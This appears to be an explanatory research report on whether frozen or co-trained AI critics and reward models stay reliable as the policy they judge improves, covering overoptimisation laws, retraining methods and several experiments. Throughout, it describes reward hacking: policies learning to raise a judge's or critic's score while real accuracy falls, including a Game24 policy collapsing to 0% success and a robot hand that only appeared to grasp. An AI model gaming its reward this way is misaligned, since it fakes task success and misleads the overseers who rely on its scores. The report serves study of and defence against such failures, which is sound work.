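# Frozen and Co-trained AI Critics: Does a Critic Stay Reliable as the Model It Judges Improves?

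## What a critic does in training and how its reliability is measured

An AI critic is a machine-learning model that assesses the outputs of another model. Developers use critics to train large language models on tasks that a simple program cannot grade, such as summarising a document, writing a proof or answering an open-ended question. The critic reads an output and returns a score, a verdict or a written comment, and training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs that the critic judges favourably. Research papers call the model being trained the actor, generator, solver or proposer. This report uses "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects an action.

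Training changes the policy and sometimes the critic too. A frozen critic keeps the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) throughout. A co-trained critic is trained along with the policy, either in alternation or at the same time. Critic fine-tuning is further training of an existing critic, usually on the current policy's outputs.

A frozen critic ends up judging outputs unlike those it learned from, because the policy soon writes differently from the models that supplied the critic's training examples. Updating the critic can help it follow these changes, but it also changes the standard the policy has to meet.

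### The training loop

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as a loop of three stages. In generation, the policy answers a batch of prompts, often several times each. In assessment, the critic evaluates the answers. In training, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rated answers more probable, and the adjusted policy starts the next round. In a small run, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100 rounds. Each round had 32 prompts with eight answers to each, so the critic assessed 25,600 answers in total.

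Two algorithms and one safeguard recur in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy and trains a second model, the value network, to estimate the score an answer is likely to get. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network and compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. The KL penalty, named after a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of its starting version.

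GRPO is a simple example of how a critic's verdict changes the policy. It weights each answer by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*). If a critic passes two answers out of eight, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passed answer then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failed answer about −0.58. If the critic passed one of the two by mistake, that flawed answer is reinforced as strongly as the sound one. If all eight answers get the same score, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

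### Four kinds of critic

A reward model gives an output a score, which training then tries to raise. Usually, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the score of A minus the score of B, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these predictions, so a score has no meaning by itself. Some reward models score only the finished answer, while process reward models score each step of the reasoning.

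A value network predicts, from a partial or complete output, how much reward the policy will have collected by the end. If success earns 1 and failure 0, with no discount for delay, the prediction is the chance of success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a value network and a reward model for final answers can share an architecture. They differ in what they predict and in where their training targets come from.

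Many reinforcement learning papers use "critic" only for the value network, which can cause confusion here. Developers normally train the value network along with the policy but freeze the reward model. Besta and colleagues explain that a fixed reward model gives the policy a stationary objective, while a value network has to keep training because it estimates the current policy's returns, which change as the policy does. PPO therefore updates the value network after every batch to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the observed returns. The phrase "the critic trains with the actor" may thus describe ordinary PPO, in which the reward model that sets the standard of quality stays frozen.

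Even a value network that is still being trained can lag behind the model it judges. *BRACE* (2026), which studies training on data from older versions of the policy, measures this lag as the average distance between the network's predictions and its targets. The distance grew from 0.114 to 0.219 as the gap between the current policy and the one that produced the data widened from 5 versions to 15, then stayed between 0.18 and 0.23 up to a gap of 50. This levelling-off is only weak evidence that the lag stops growing, because the method limits how much old data can influence the targets.

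A verifier decides whether an answer or a proof is correct. Many current verifiers are language models that write out their reasoning and then give a one-word verdict. Papers also use the word for programs that compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. These programs serve as external checks, meaning sources of truth outside the critic, but they also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key.

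The fourth kind of critic writes feedback that points out a fault and may suggest a repair, and the policy then revises its output. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes such critics from reward models because their comments must be useful for revising outputs as well as for telling good ones from bad. For example, a comment that the third step drops a minus sign identifies an error the policy can correct, whereas the training algorithm uses a score of 0.2 only to make the answer less likely.

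### Three reasons why a fixed critic may fail

Distribution shift is the difference between the outputs a critic was trained on and those it now assesses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) formalize its effect by comparing the reward model that best fits human preferences on the starting policy's outputs with the one that best fits them on the current policy's outputs. On current outputs, the first can never fit better than the second, and typically the two fit equally well only at the first training step. Collecting more labels on old outputs does not remove the difference. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly, so the best fit depends on which outputs are used. It also explains the KL penalty, which keeps the policy's outputs close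 to those the reward model was trained on.

A developer can detect distribution shift by labeling a sample of answers from the starting policy and another from the current policy, then comparing the critic's errors on each. Shift appears as a higher error rate on the current sample. The critic may reject sound answers written in an unfamiliar style, and it may accept flawed ones.

Exploitation means that the policy raises the critic's score without raising real quality. This requires no intent, because an output that the critic scores too highly becomes more probable, appears more often in the next round and collects more reward. Training therefore selects for errors in the policy's favour, and they grow. The sign of exploitation is that the critic's score climbs while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a law to this divergence in 2023.

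In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems, using a frozen judge of 3 billion parameters that saw no reference answers. Over 150 steps, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 69% to 90%, while the policy's accuracy went from 61% to 59%. The share of wrong answers in the training samples that the judge accepted rose from 36% to about 78%. To check whether the training recipe was too weak to improve accuracy, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward, and accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. A smaller policy of 0.5 billion parameters showed no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy under the judge is much weaker evidence that the judge's reward was at fault. The models are small, and each pairing had two to four runs.

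A critic's error rate matters less here than whether the policy can reproduce the error. Gupta and Joshi contrast two experiments. In one, a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from about 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% under clean rewards. In the other, Egashira and colleagues built a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a similar flaw that occurred only half the time, because using the word then brought too little advantage.

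A critic may also miss errors that are too subtle for it to detect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models as both writers and verifiers of answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the writers were stronger, and accepted only a slightly larger share of correct ones. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite from this work, the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 68% to 17%. No writer had trained against any verifier, so exploitation cannot explain the fall.

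A critic with this problem detects fewer errors from any sufficiently capable writer, including one that was never trained on the critic's rewards. Fine-tuning the critic on fresh labelled examples is a further test. If detection recovers, the critic had the ability to find the errors but lacked the examples. If detection does not recover and a stronger critic finds the errors, the original critic lacked the ability.

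In practice the causes mix. In Wang's experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong answer in which every step was correct until the final line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. The correct steps make the error subtle, and a policy can learn during training to produce more answers like this.

### Ranking, calibration and usefulness of feedback

Reliability covers several properties, and a critic can lose one while keeping another. Ranking accuracy, or AUC, is the chance that the critic scores a random correct output above a random incorrect one; guessing gives 0.5. A critic is calibrated if its scores match how often outputs are correct, so about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 should be correct. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping outputs into score bands, finding the gap between the average score and the share of correct outputs in each band, and averaging the gaps.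 A critic that gave every output the same score, equal to the overall share of correct outputs, would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured both properties on answers from the policy as it trained. Their judge, a model of about 26 billion parameters, stayed frozen and never saw the answer key. On a broad set of training problems, its AUC was 0.956 and its average calibration gap was 0.074, with scores slightly too low. In a separate run on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the AUC was still 0.89, but the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct when only 17% were. The judge had been calibrated on labelled answers of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not carry over to the harder set. The company behind the study built the judge and did only one training run per reward, so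 the figures need independent confirmation.

Calibration can also change while ranking stays the same. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), a study of correcting language-model judges' scores, reports a median rank correlation with human judgements of 0.494 both before and after correction. Any correction that preserves the order of scores must leave rank correlation unchanged. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that better-calibrated reward models tend to have higher benchmark accuracy, though the correlation is imperfect.

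Which property matters depends on how the developer uses the score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount does no harm to the update. It does do harm when a fixed threshold turns scores into verdicts, or when someone compares scores across prompts or months. GRPO needs the critic to rank answers to the same prompt correctly. An AUC pooled over all prompts can overstate this ability, since part of it may come from telling easy problems from hard ones. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's broad run, the judge had a pooled AUC of 0.956 but put the correct answer first in only 59% of the groups with one correct answer out of eight, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

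When a critic gives feedback, it also matters how useful that feedback is to the policy that reads it. *Critique-RL* (2025) distinguishes discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from helpfulness, the ability to elicit a better revision, and finds the two related but separable. For example, a critic can correctly reject a proof but point its writer to the wrong line. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which studies web page generation, critics trained for only one of these abilities did worse than a critic trained for both, and which single ability helped more depended on the benchmark.

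The direct test of a comment's usefulness is whether the policy does better after reading it. A variant tests whether the critic has correctly located the error. Agnihotri and Kapoor had the policy restart 800 failed solutions from just before the step the judge had flagged, and again from just after it. Restarts succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the flagged step and 6.9% from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the two rates were nearly the same (9.1% and 9.7%).

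### An invented example: the same critic and a better policy

Some measures of reliability change even when the critic's behaviour does not. In an invented example, a critic catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. At the start of training, half of the policy's answers are flawed, and later only 5% are. In the last column, the critic also gets worse and catches only 50% of flawed answers.

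| Per 1,000 answers | 50% flawed, critic catches 80% | 5% flawed, critic catches 80% | 5% flawed, critic catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | 400 | 40 | 25 |
| Sound but flagged | 50 | 95 | 95 |
| Flawed but passed | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Sound and passed | 450 | 855 | 855 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 30% | 21% |
| Share of passed answers that are flawed | 18% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
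| Share of all verdicts that are right | 85% | 89.5% | 88% |

The critic's own error rates are the same in the first and second columns, but the policy has changed and flawed answers have become rare. Even a modest false-alarm rate on the many sound answers now produces more false alarms than true ones, so seven flags in ten are false. A person who reads the flags would therefore conclude that the critic had deteriorated, while a person who uses the passed answers would find a smaller share of them flawed and conclude that it had improved.

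The third column shows how a critic can get much worse without an obvious sign. It now misses half of the flawed answers, yet the answers it passes are still far cleaner than at the start. Its rejection rate, the share of all answers it flags, barely moves, from 13.5% to 12%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track rejection rates along with score distributions, disagreement among verifiers and high scores that lack independent support. In this example, the rejection rate alone would give almost no warning. To detect the decline, a developer must label passed answers as well as flagged ones, and at a 5% error rate it takes about 2,000 labels to find 100 flawed answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

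Youden's index, J, is a measure for training that does not include the policy's error rate. It is the share of sound answers that the critic passes minus the share of flawed answers that it passes. The invented critic's J starts at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and falls to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In the mathematical model of GRPO by Rad and colleagues, the policy improves when J is above zero, drifts when J is zero, and gets worse when J is below zero. Their experiments on Python programming, with artificial errors in the rewards, reproduced the boundary at zero.

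The speed of learning depends on the policy. With the invented numbers and the same critic, the formula gives a rate of improvement at 5% flawed answers that is about one-nineteenth of the rate at 50%. The fall in detection then lowers that rate by a further 40%. The formula assumes that the critic's mistakes are random among sound answers and among flawed ones. This assumption fails once a policy has found a way to trigger false approval, and J measured before training then predicts little.

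### The case for freezing and the case for co-training

A frozen critic applies the same standard throughout training, so a developer can compare scores from the first week and the tenth. An audit of the critic also stays valid for the weights in use, although its error rates may change with the policy's outputs. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about audio, reports that when the critic changes at every step, the same line of reasoning can earn a high score at one step and a lower one at the next, which makes the policy's updates unstable. Besta and colleagues point out that a frozen model needs no gradients or optimiser memory, so engineers can compress it, copy it or run it on separate machines. Freezing also prevents the policy's training from altering the critic. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward model in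 simulated environments for this reason, since without a safeguard, a model that kept learning from the observed reward would have learned to reward the exploit. This protection depended on how well the model was initially fitted, and in one environment where the fit missed the true reward, the policy exploited the frozen model.

A co-trained critic can adapt as the policy's errors change, whereas a critic trained only on early errors keeps looking for faults that no longer occur. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), on agents that act in simulated environments, reports that on an online-shopping task a frozen critic looked strong early in training but fell behind an updated one later, as the remaining errors became subtler. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds that the policy's ability to use advice also changes, so a comment that helped an early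 version may be redundant for a later one, while advice that was once too hard to follow becomes usable. The critic need not be updated continuously. Ackermann and colleagues consider retraining after every policy update too resource-intensive, so they retrain their reward model at intervals. *AudioRSI* replaces its critic with the current policy at fixed intervals, but only if the policy's accuracy on a batch of training problems is at least as high as the old critic's.

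## Reward models trained once and retrained

A developer who trains a reward model on early outputs and then freezes it needs to know how far the policy can move before the score becomes misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a model in place of human judges, because the experiment needed more human labels than they could afford. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined true quality. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. The researchers then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to raise its score from one of these smaller models, which stayed frozen, and tracked the gold score.

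The frozen model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern that Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

### A law for the frozen reward model

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, so it grows as training changes the policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The constant α sets how much the policy gains as d increases, and β sets how quickly that gain erodes.

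The peak lies where the slope is zero. The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance the gain equals β times d. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out, and beyond that point the policy is worse than before training. For α/β = 3, the formula gives these values:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score, as a share of the peak |
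|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 14 | 85% |
| 7.4 | 55 | 100% |
| 14.8 | 218 | 61% |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0% |

Stopping at half the best distance loses 15% of the possible gain, while going to twice the best distance loses 39%. A developer who is unsure of the best distance therefore loses less by stopping early.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. If β falls by a quarter in the example, α/β rises from 3 to 4, which moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 20.1 and roughly doubles the gold score at the peak. A larger frozen model therefore delays the decline but does not prevent it.

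Policy size mattered less. When Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter policy instead of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, it gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same. In this experiment, then, the reward model did not become unreliable sooner with a more capable policy. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, and responses to the instruction-following task may contain few of the subtle errors that Zhou and colleagues' verifiers missed in the work of stronger writers.

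In this setup, the KL penalty made the policy stop closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

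More labels also help a frozen reward model, though with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. If the gain were strictly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

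That experiment selected among existing answers and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality. Retraining breaks this assumption because earlier labels have already shaped the policy that produces the new pairs. The finding that extra labels help little therefore applies to a reward model trained once, and fresh labels on current outputs may help more.

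### Retraining with new labels

Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate what retraining could achieve. They suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of retraining is thus βd log k. With α/β = 3, a policy trained against a single reward model returns to its starting quality at a distance of 20.1. Four reward models, each used for a distance of about 5, would give a gain nearly four times the single model's peak. Because the benefit grows logarithmically, each round adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd.

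Retraining does not change the α term, which Gao and colleagues connect with random error in the scores. A policy that selects for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. Under their simplest assumptions, if random errors vary as much as true quality does, a ten-point rise in the score brings an expected rise of only five points in quality. They interpret the β term as mostly reflecting outputs outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but the policy may learn to write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. New labels on those answers can correct the reward model.

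Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining directly over four rounds (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. A new reward model then trained on the labels, always starting from the same base model, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million or 160 million. Wolf and colleagues compared three choices that a developer has to make in each round:

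| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest labels only; all labels so far; a fixed-size sample from every round | Keeping all labels worked best |
| Reward | Newest reward model; average or lowest score of all models so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter models; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
| Policy's starting point | Latest policy; a blend of earlier and later weights; the base policy | Restarting from the base policy was most robust |

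Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score dropped below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence with all three ways of choosing preference data, provided the policy restarted from the base model. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

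Part of the improvement came from having more labels, since a reward model trained on all the data had four times as many in the fourth round as in the first. But training on only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, with no more labels in the fourth round than in the first, so labels on recent outputs help even when their number stays the same. The small datasets may exaggerate the benefit of keeping all the labels. Wolf and colleagues collected only 1,000 comparisons per round, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. That threshold may not apply here, because the two setups use different models.

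Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of each reward model's scores with the gold model's. In every round, the two distributions moved further apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. Retraining extended the range over which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still train beyond it.

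Restarting from the base policy discards any exploits the policy has learned, while the labels collected from it remain in the reward model's training data. A policy that continued from its latest version had to unlearn those exploits and did not recover. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs, which leaves further training less to select from. Blending old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not restore the runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting also discards the policy's real progress, which it must relearn within a single round.

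This result seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' formula, in which the policy continues from one round to the next and still benefits. But in their calculation, each round can end well before the gold score peaks. In the worked example, each reward model covers a distance of 5, and the peak is at 7.4. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for a fixed number of steps, often past the peak. Their experiment therefore shows that an overoptimised policy is hard to repair, but not whether continuing would work if each round stopped before the peak. They recommend early stopping for developers who do not restart from the base policy.

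### Retraining with the old labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original ones and change how much each counts. A pair of answers that the current policy is likely to write gets more weight, and a pair that it has stopped writing gets less. The reward model then minimises the average, over all the old pairs, of

w × −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

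Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the usual formula for preference probabilities. The weight w is the probability that the current policy would write both answers, divided by the probability that the starting policy would. With enough data, this weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new pairs from the current policy, so no one has to label new pairs.

An invented example has two old pairs:

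| | Starting probabilities (preferred, rejected) | Current probabilities (preferred, rejected) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5 |
| Pair 2 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.0025 / 0.02 = 0.125 |

Suppose reward model A ranks pair 1 correctly by one point and pair 2 wrongly by one point, while reward model B does the reverse. A correct ranking has a loss of 0.31 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.31, so without weights both models have an average loss of 0.81. With weights, the loss is 0.32 for A and 1.00 for B. Retraining therefore favours A, which is accurate on the answers that the policy now writes.

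Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained against a frozen reward model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With two reweighted retrainings, the figure was 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three to four percentage points. In a single longer run on summaries, the win rate rose from 71.7% with three reward models in succession to 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five, so here too the benefit levelled off. The extra training added little time, lengthening a run from 549 minutes to 653.

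Reweighting may account for only part of this improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty so that, after each retraining, it kept the policy near its most recent version instead of its starting one. With this change alone and the original reward model frozen, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. About two-thirds of the gain therefore required no retraining, though the exact share is uncertain because they ran each variant only once.

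The weights can also become very large, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If the current policy makes every token 10% more likely than the starting policy did, a pair of 100-token answers gets a weight of about 190 million. A few such pairs would dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward model's error. The limit is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a doubling of that weight takes about four times as many labels.

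To avoid this, they raised each weight to the power 0.001 in their language experiments, which turns 190 million into about 1.02, and a second adjustment shrinks it further. This makes the weights so nearly equal that the method comes close to plain retraining on the old data. They compared powers from 0.001 to 0.03, and the results showed no clear trend. They did not test a power of zero, which would have made every weight equal and shown what reweighting adds. They used the full weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum.

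Reweighting also cannot make up for examples missing from the old data. In theory the method covers every possible answer, because a language model gives any text a probability above zero, but a finite dataset contains only some of those answers. If the policy starts producing a kind of flawed answer that appears in none of the old pairs, there is no example to give more weight to, and correcting the reward model requires new labels.

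### A reward model for each step, tested against real outcomes

In some tasks, the environment supplies new labels without human labeling. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a policy on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The game determines whether the agent has succeeded, so this experiment needs no gold model. The policy and the reward model each had 3 billion parameters.

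Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, scores each action by how likely it is to lead to success, which makes its reward model a kind of value network. The current policy plays the games many times, and the target score for an action in a given situation is the average outcome of all attempts that took that action there. If six of eight attempts succeeded after the agent opened the fridge, the target is 0.75, ignoring any discount for delay. The reward model learns to predict these targets, and the policy trains to choose actions with higher predicted scores.

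With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate peaked at 82%. After 400 training steps, it began to fall towards 70%, while the reward model's scores on validation games kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on separate parts of the data, hoping that disagreement among them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together. The decline showed up only in the game's own results, and Choudhury describes how to detect it without those results as an open question.

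AgentPRM retrains the reward model in each round on new attempts by the latest policy. The KL penalty then keeps the policy near the version that made those attempts. On new games, the success rate rose from 64.9% before training to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. The test set had about 134 games, so the last gain is about three games and could be chance. Within each round, success levelled off as the policy moved beyond the reward model's data, and retraining let the policy improve again.

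The experiment does not separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. Choudhury reports 10,000 attempts per round when describing the setup but 70,000 in a later comparison. If 70,000 is right, the reward models in the successful rounds had seven times as much data as the one the policy exploited.

### What a gold model can and cannot show about human judgement

A gold model lets researchers score every version of a policy, even far past the point where a developer would stop, and repeat the experiment under different conditions. This makes it well suited to comparing methods that differ in whether they keep old labels or where they restart the policy. In AgentPRM, a learned score and real success also diverged, which suggests that the divergence does not depend on the simulation.

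The distances and percentages are less likely to carry over to human judges. They depend on how well a small reward model can imitate a particular larger one, and people may be harder to imitate. People also contradict themselves and each other, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. Aouad and colleagues simulated this inconsistency by randomly reversing about a third of the labels, and their law still fitted, though less closely. Ackermann and colleagues replaced their gold model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, for both labels and evaluation, and the win rate again rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%. Their result is therefore less likely to depend on one gold model, but they still used a language model in place of human judges.

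A gold model may also share faults with the reward models that learn from it. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility, and all the models in their experiments belonged to the GPT-3 family. For instance, if both models overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident but no more accurate will score higher on both. The gap between the scores then understates how much the policy has exploited the reward model.

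The most serious omission in these simulations is that an output that fools the reward model can also fool a human labeler. The gold model's judgment is correct by definition, so a new label always exposes an exploit. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people who watched it approved, and more labels from them on the same view would have reinforced the error.

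## Two frozen critics: one exploited, one that held up

On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems with known answers, a program can check whether the policy succeeded, so researchers can measure a critic's errors directly, without a gold model. Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested frozen value networks on such tasks and got opposite results. In one, the policy learned to produce answers that the critic rated almost certain to succeed, though all of them were wrong. In the other, a frozen critic replaced the answer key for about 300 training steps, and the policy ended up performing about as well as one trained on the key.

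### Game24: training through the critic

In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a 105-million-parameter policy on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers, using each once, to reach 24. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, one answer is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. The test puzzles used 269 sets of numbers that the policy had never seen in any order.

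This policy is a flow model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole answer at once over 64 steps, whereas most language models choose one token at a time. Until the last step, the answer consists of 56 positions with 512 numbers each, about 29,000 in all. The last step turns these numbers into text.

A small change in these numbers usually leaves the text and the program's verdict unchanged, so the verdict can't be used to tell which way to adjust them. Han and colleagues solved this by training a critic to predict success from the unfinished answer. The critic was a copy of the policy's network with a small added part, the head, that outputs the prediction. They trained it on 16,000 attempts by the starting policy, each labeled with the program's verdict. Halfway through the refinement, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the outcomes. Among eight attempts at the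 same puzzle, its first choice was correct 96% of the time, compared with 53% for a random choice.

In each update, the policy refined an answer up to a randomly chosen middle step. The training algorithm then calculated how the critic's prediction would respond to a small change in each weight of the policy, using the chain rule:

slope of prediction with respect to weights = (slope of prediction with respect to the answer's numbers) × (slope of those numbers with respect to weights)

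It moved the weights in the direction that raised the prediction. In other words, the policy received gradients through the critic.

GRPO uses only the scores of finished answers, so training can reinforce an overrated answer only after the policy has produced it. Gradients through the critic point towards higher-scoring answers even if the policy has never produced them, and some of those answers score higher because of the critic's errors.

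An accurate critic can still have the wrong slope. In an invented example, a property x of the answer has no effect on success, which is always 60% likely, but the critic predicts 0.6 + 0.5x. The starting policy's answers all have x between −0.02 and 0.02, so the critic is never off by more than one percentage point. Training follows the critic's slope and pushes x to 0.4. The critic now predicts 80%, while the true chance is still 60%. Han and colleagues show that the error in each update depends on the difference between the critic's slope and the true slope at the states the current policy visits.

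### What refitting the critic changed

Han and colleagues compared a frozen critic with versions that they kept training. The policy's accuracy before this training was 44.0%.

| Critic before policy training | Correlation with outcomes | During policy training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.93 | Head refitted | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Full version | 0.93 | Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |
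| Full version | 0.93 | Head and network copy trained | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Network copy not fine-tuned | 0.65 | Head refitted | 51.7% | 13.4% |
| Part of the input missing | 0.53 | Head refitted | 47.0% | 12.9% |
| Random starting weights | 0.43 | Head refitted | 37.9% | 4.1% |

With the frozen critic, accuracy first rose and then collapsed. Between 250 and 1,500 updates, the critic's score on the training batch climbed from about 3 logits to more than 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so 3 logits means a 95% chance of success, which was already too optimistic after 250 updates. A score of 80 logits means a chance of failure below one in 10³⁴.

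The policy was trained to raise the critic's logit, which has no upper limit. Raising the logit from 3 to 80 adds less than five percentage points to the predicted chance of success but adds 77 to the quantity that training maximises, so the policy could always gain more by exploiting the critic. Using the probability instead would have removed most of this incentive. But in a run with a refitted critic, that change lowered the best accuracy by 4.0 points, because the probability barely changes with the logit when the critic is nearly certain. Han and colleagues did not report the effect of this change with a frozen critic.

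Refitting took place after each policy update. The new policy attempted 32 fresh puzzles, the program marked the attempts, and the critic's head took two training steps on the most recent 16,384 marked examples, which covered the last 512 updates. Every ten updates, the algorithm measured the critic's ranking accuracy (AUC) on the newest 256 examples, and if it was below 0.9, the head took eight extra steps. Over 1,500 updates, refitting used 48,000 marked attempts, three times as many as the critic's original training. The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of fresh labels and an updated critic.

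Han and colleagues report that a better frozen critic, such as one trained on more attempts, did not prevent the exploit, but they give no figures for these runs. Refitting the head was not enough when the critic started out weak, as the last three rows of the table show. The critic needed both a good initial representation of the answers and regular correction of its head. Training the whole critic prevented the collapse but gave much less improvement, possibly because it changes the policy's objective more between updates. Han and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to keep most of the critic fixed.

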